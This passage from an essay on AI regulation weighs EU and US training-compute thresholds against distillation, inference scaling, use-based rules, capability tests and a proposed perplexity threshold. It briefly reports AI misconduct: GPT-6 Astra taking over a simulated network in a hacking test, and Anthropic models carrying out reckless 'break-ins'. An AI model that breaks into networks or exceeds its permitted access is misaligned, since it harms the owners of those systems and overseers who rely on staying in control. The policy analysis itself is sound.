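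That is almost four times the European threshold for systemic risk, but less than half the American one. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, but an error of that size wouldn't change either result.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10^22, because its developer trained it on about an eleventh as much text.

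Speech systems use far less computing power. The original large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, has about 1.55 billion parameters and was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. Its network divides each second of sound into 50 steps. If each step counts as a token and training went through the recordings three times, D is about 3.7 × 10^11 and the rule gives 3.4 × 10^21 operations. Even this estimate, which is probably too high because each step passes through only part of the network, is about 1/3,000 of the European threshold for systemic risk.

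Microsoft trained its voice cloner, VALL-E, on 16 V100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, those chips would have done 6.3 × 10^22 operations in a year and needed about 160 years to reach 10^25.

Using more compute wouldn't bring such a system under these European rules, because they cover only general-purpose models. The European Commission's examples are a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech and another trained with as many only to read text aloud. Neither is covered if it can do nothing else well. The rules therefore exclude the clearest counterexamples to the threshold argument.

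### Better methods and longer reasoning

A compute threshold depends on a modest version of the speed argument, that models trained with more compute are more capable. This is broadly true while methods stay the same. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in mid-2024 could be matched with about 3 × 10^23 two years later. A developer could then stay below the threshold and build the model without notifying anyone.

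The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026. Better methods are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, since smaller companies will be able to cross it and some models above it may turn out to be fairly safe.

The Act's standard for high-impact capabilities also rises as the most advanced models improve. But a model that can break into a hospital's network is still dangerous after a better model comes out, unless the hospital has improved its defenses.

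Developers can also train a small model to copy a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a way to get comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold. The Commission generally counts the compute used to produce the answers, but not the compute used to train the large model.

Thresholds based on training compute also leave out test-time compute, which a model uses to produce answers (inference). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, imagines a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much compute on each answer. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can be worth a three- to tenfold increase in training. The four tenfold increases in this example would then be worth a factor of 81 to 10,000, so the model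 would perform like one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 operations. Even the low end is well above the European threshold. In practice, the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, so the model may not reach the high end.

Paying for that much reasoning on every question would be ruinous, but a criminal with one valuable target needs it only once.

Ord would still keep compute thresholds, because the most capable models will probably combine large training runs with long reasoning. He considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to reason at length. He points out that the European duties apply only once a company puts a model on the EU market, so it could use a much stronger one internally without outsiders knowing. One of Anthropic's break-ins showed that internal models can do harm too.

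### Whether a crude measure is good enough

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." None of the policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. When Hooker wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold of 10^26, but much smaller models already produced toxic text and leaked private details from their training data. Researchers also had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

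Hooker points out that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. But the legal measure is compute, not parameter count. By the 6 × P × D rule, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, because it trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. That is still a large reduction for models released seven months apart, but much smaller than the difference in size.

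Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its capabilities, and capabilities predict its risks, but none of these links is reliable. They would use compute only as an "initial filter" to decide which models need testing, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs. US environmental assessments similarly examine a pollutant's harm in detail only if its concentration exceeds a set level.

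This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose only some time and money on tests. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter exempts them from these tests. The Commission can add such a model to its list, but only after somebody notices it. Heim and Koessler accept that the filter will miss some risky models, and they leave part of the problem to other laws.

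Their recommendation to count only the compute used for initial training on text is outdated. They made it because later training usually added about 1% to the total, but Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training when it built Grok 4 in 2025. The EU's threshold for systemic risk applies to the two combined.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that changes each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A changing threshold would keep up with the technology, but it would compare models with each other, so regulators would always check the top few percent, however dangerous or harmless the rest were.

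### Rules by use

It makes more sense to regulate how people use a voice cloner than how much computing power went into training it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes rules that apply regardless of training compute. Since August 2, 2026, companies that supply systems for generating audio, images, video or text have had to mark the output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until December 2. Anyone who uses a deepfake professionally must also tell its viewers or listeners that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

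The EU bans some uses of AI outright. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists eight bans in force since February 2025 and two added this year. The two new bans took effect on December 2, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. They cover systems that generate intimate material of real people without their consent, including audio, or child sexual abuse material. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier breaks the law if it intended its system to generate such material, or if such output was foreseeable and it failed to take reasonable precautions.

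These rules cover narrow systems that a compute threshold misses, but they don't help much against people who ignore the law. The Act exempts people who make deepfakes privately unless they regularly earn money from them, so a fraudster who lives off cloned voices seems to be legally required to label each fake call, a rule he would obviously ignore. Lawmakers also have to think of a harmful use before they can ban it. And the Act doesn't cover military systems, so it couldn't stop a government from connecting a faulty warning system to its missiles.

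### Tests of dangerous capability

Regulators could also set thresholds based on what a model can do. Ord notes that the EU could do this under its existing Act, while California would need to change its law.

A test such as AISI's Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6 Astra took over, detects hacking ability whether it came from more compute, better methods or longer reasoning. Running the test costs very little compared with training a model.

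But testers need at least a partly trained model, so they can't use such a test to decide which planned training runs need protection from thieves. They may also fail to bring out an ability that somebody else later finds, or a tendency like the recklessness behind Anthropic's break-ins. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors need to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses.

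Each test also covers only the harm its designers had in mind. A hacking test, for example, would not show whether a voice cloner can fool listeners. Regulators could test for that separately, as researchers already do.

### The perplexity proposal

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

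perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is calculated from a model's average loss per token, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the scaling-law example from Gundlach and colleagues, ten times the compute lowered perplexity from 110 to 64.

A perplexity threshold would cover some models that a compute threshold misses. If a developer finds a way to reach a perplexity of 64 with a sixth of the compute, the model could fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity would still be 64. Developers can also forecast perplexity before training, unlike a particular dangerous ability.

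Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the European Commission cites for its 6 × P × D rule. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

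The objection that perplexity is a poor measure of capability is hard to answer. A model can learn arithmetic while its average loss barely changes, and reinforcement learning rewards it for solving problems rather than predicting text. Perplexity also doesn't account for the extra reasoning a model does before it answers. A perplexity limit would therefore give companies a reason to seek new abilities through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears. They could also get around the limit by making a model slightly worse at predicting the kind of text used in the test, with little effect on its other work.

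Perplexity is also a strange way to compare machines with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were far below human level at most other things. Perplexity has no clear meaning for a voice cloner, since the program reads out text that someone else wrote.
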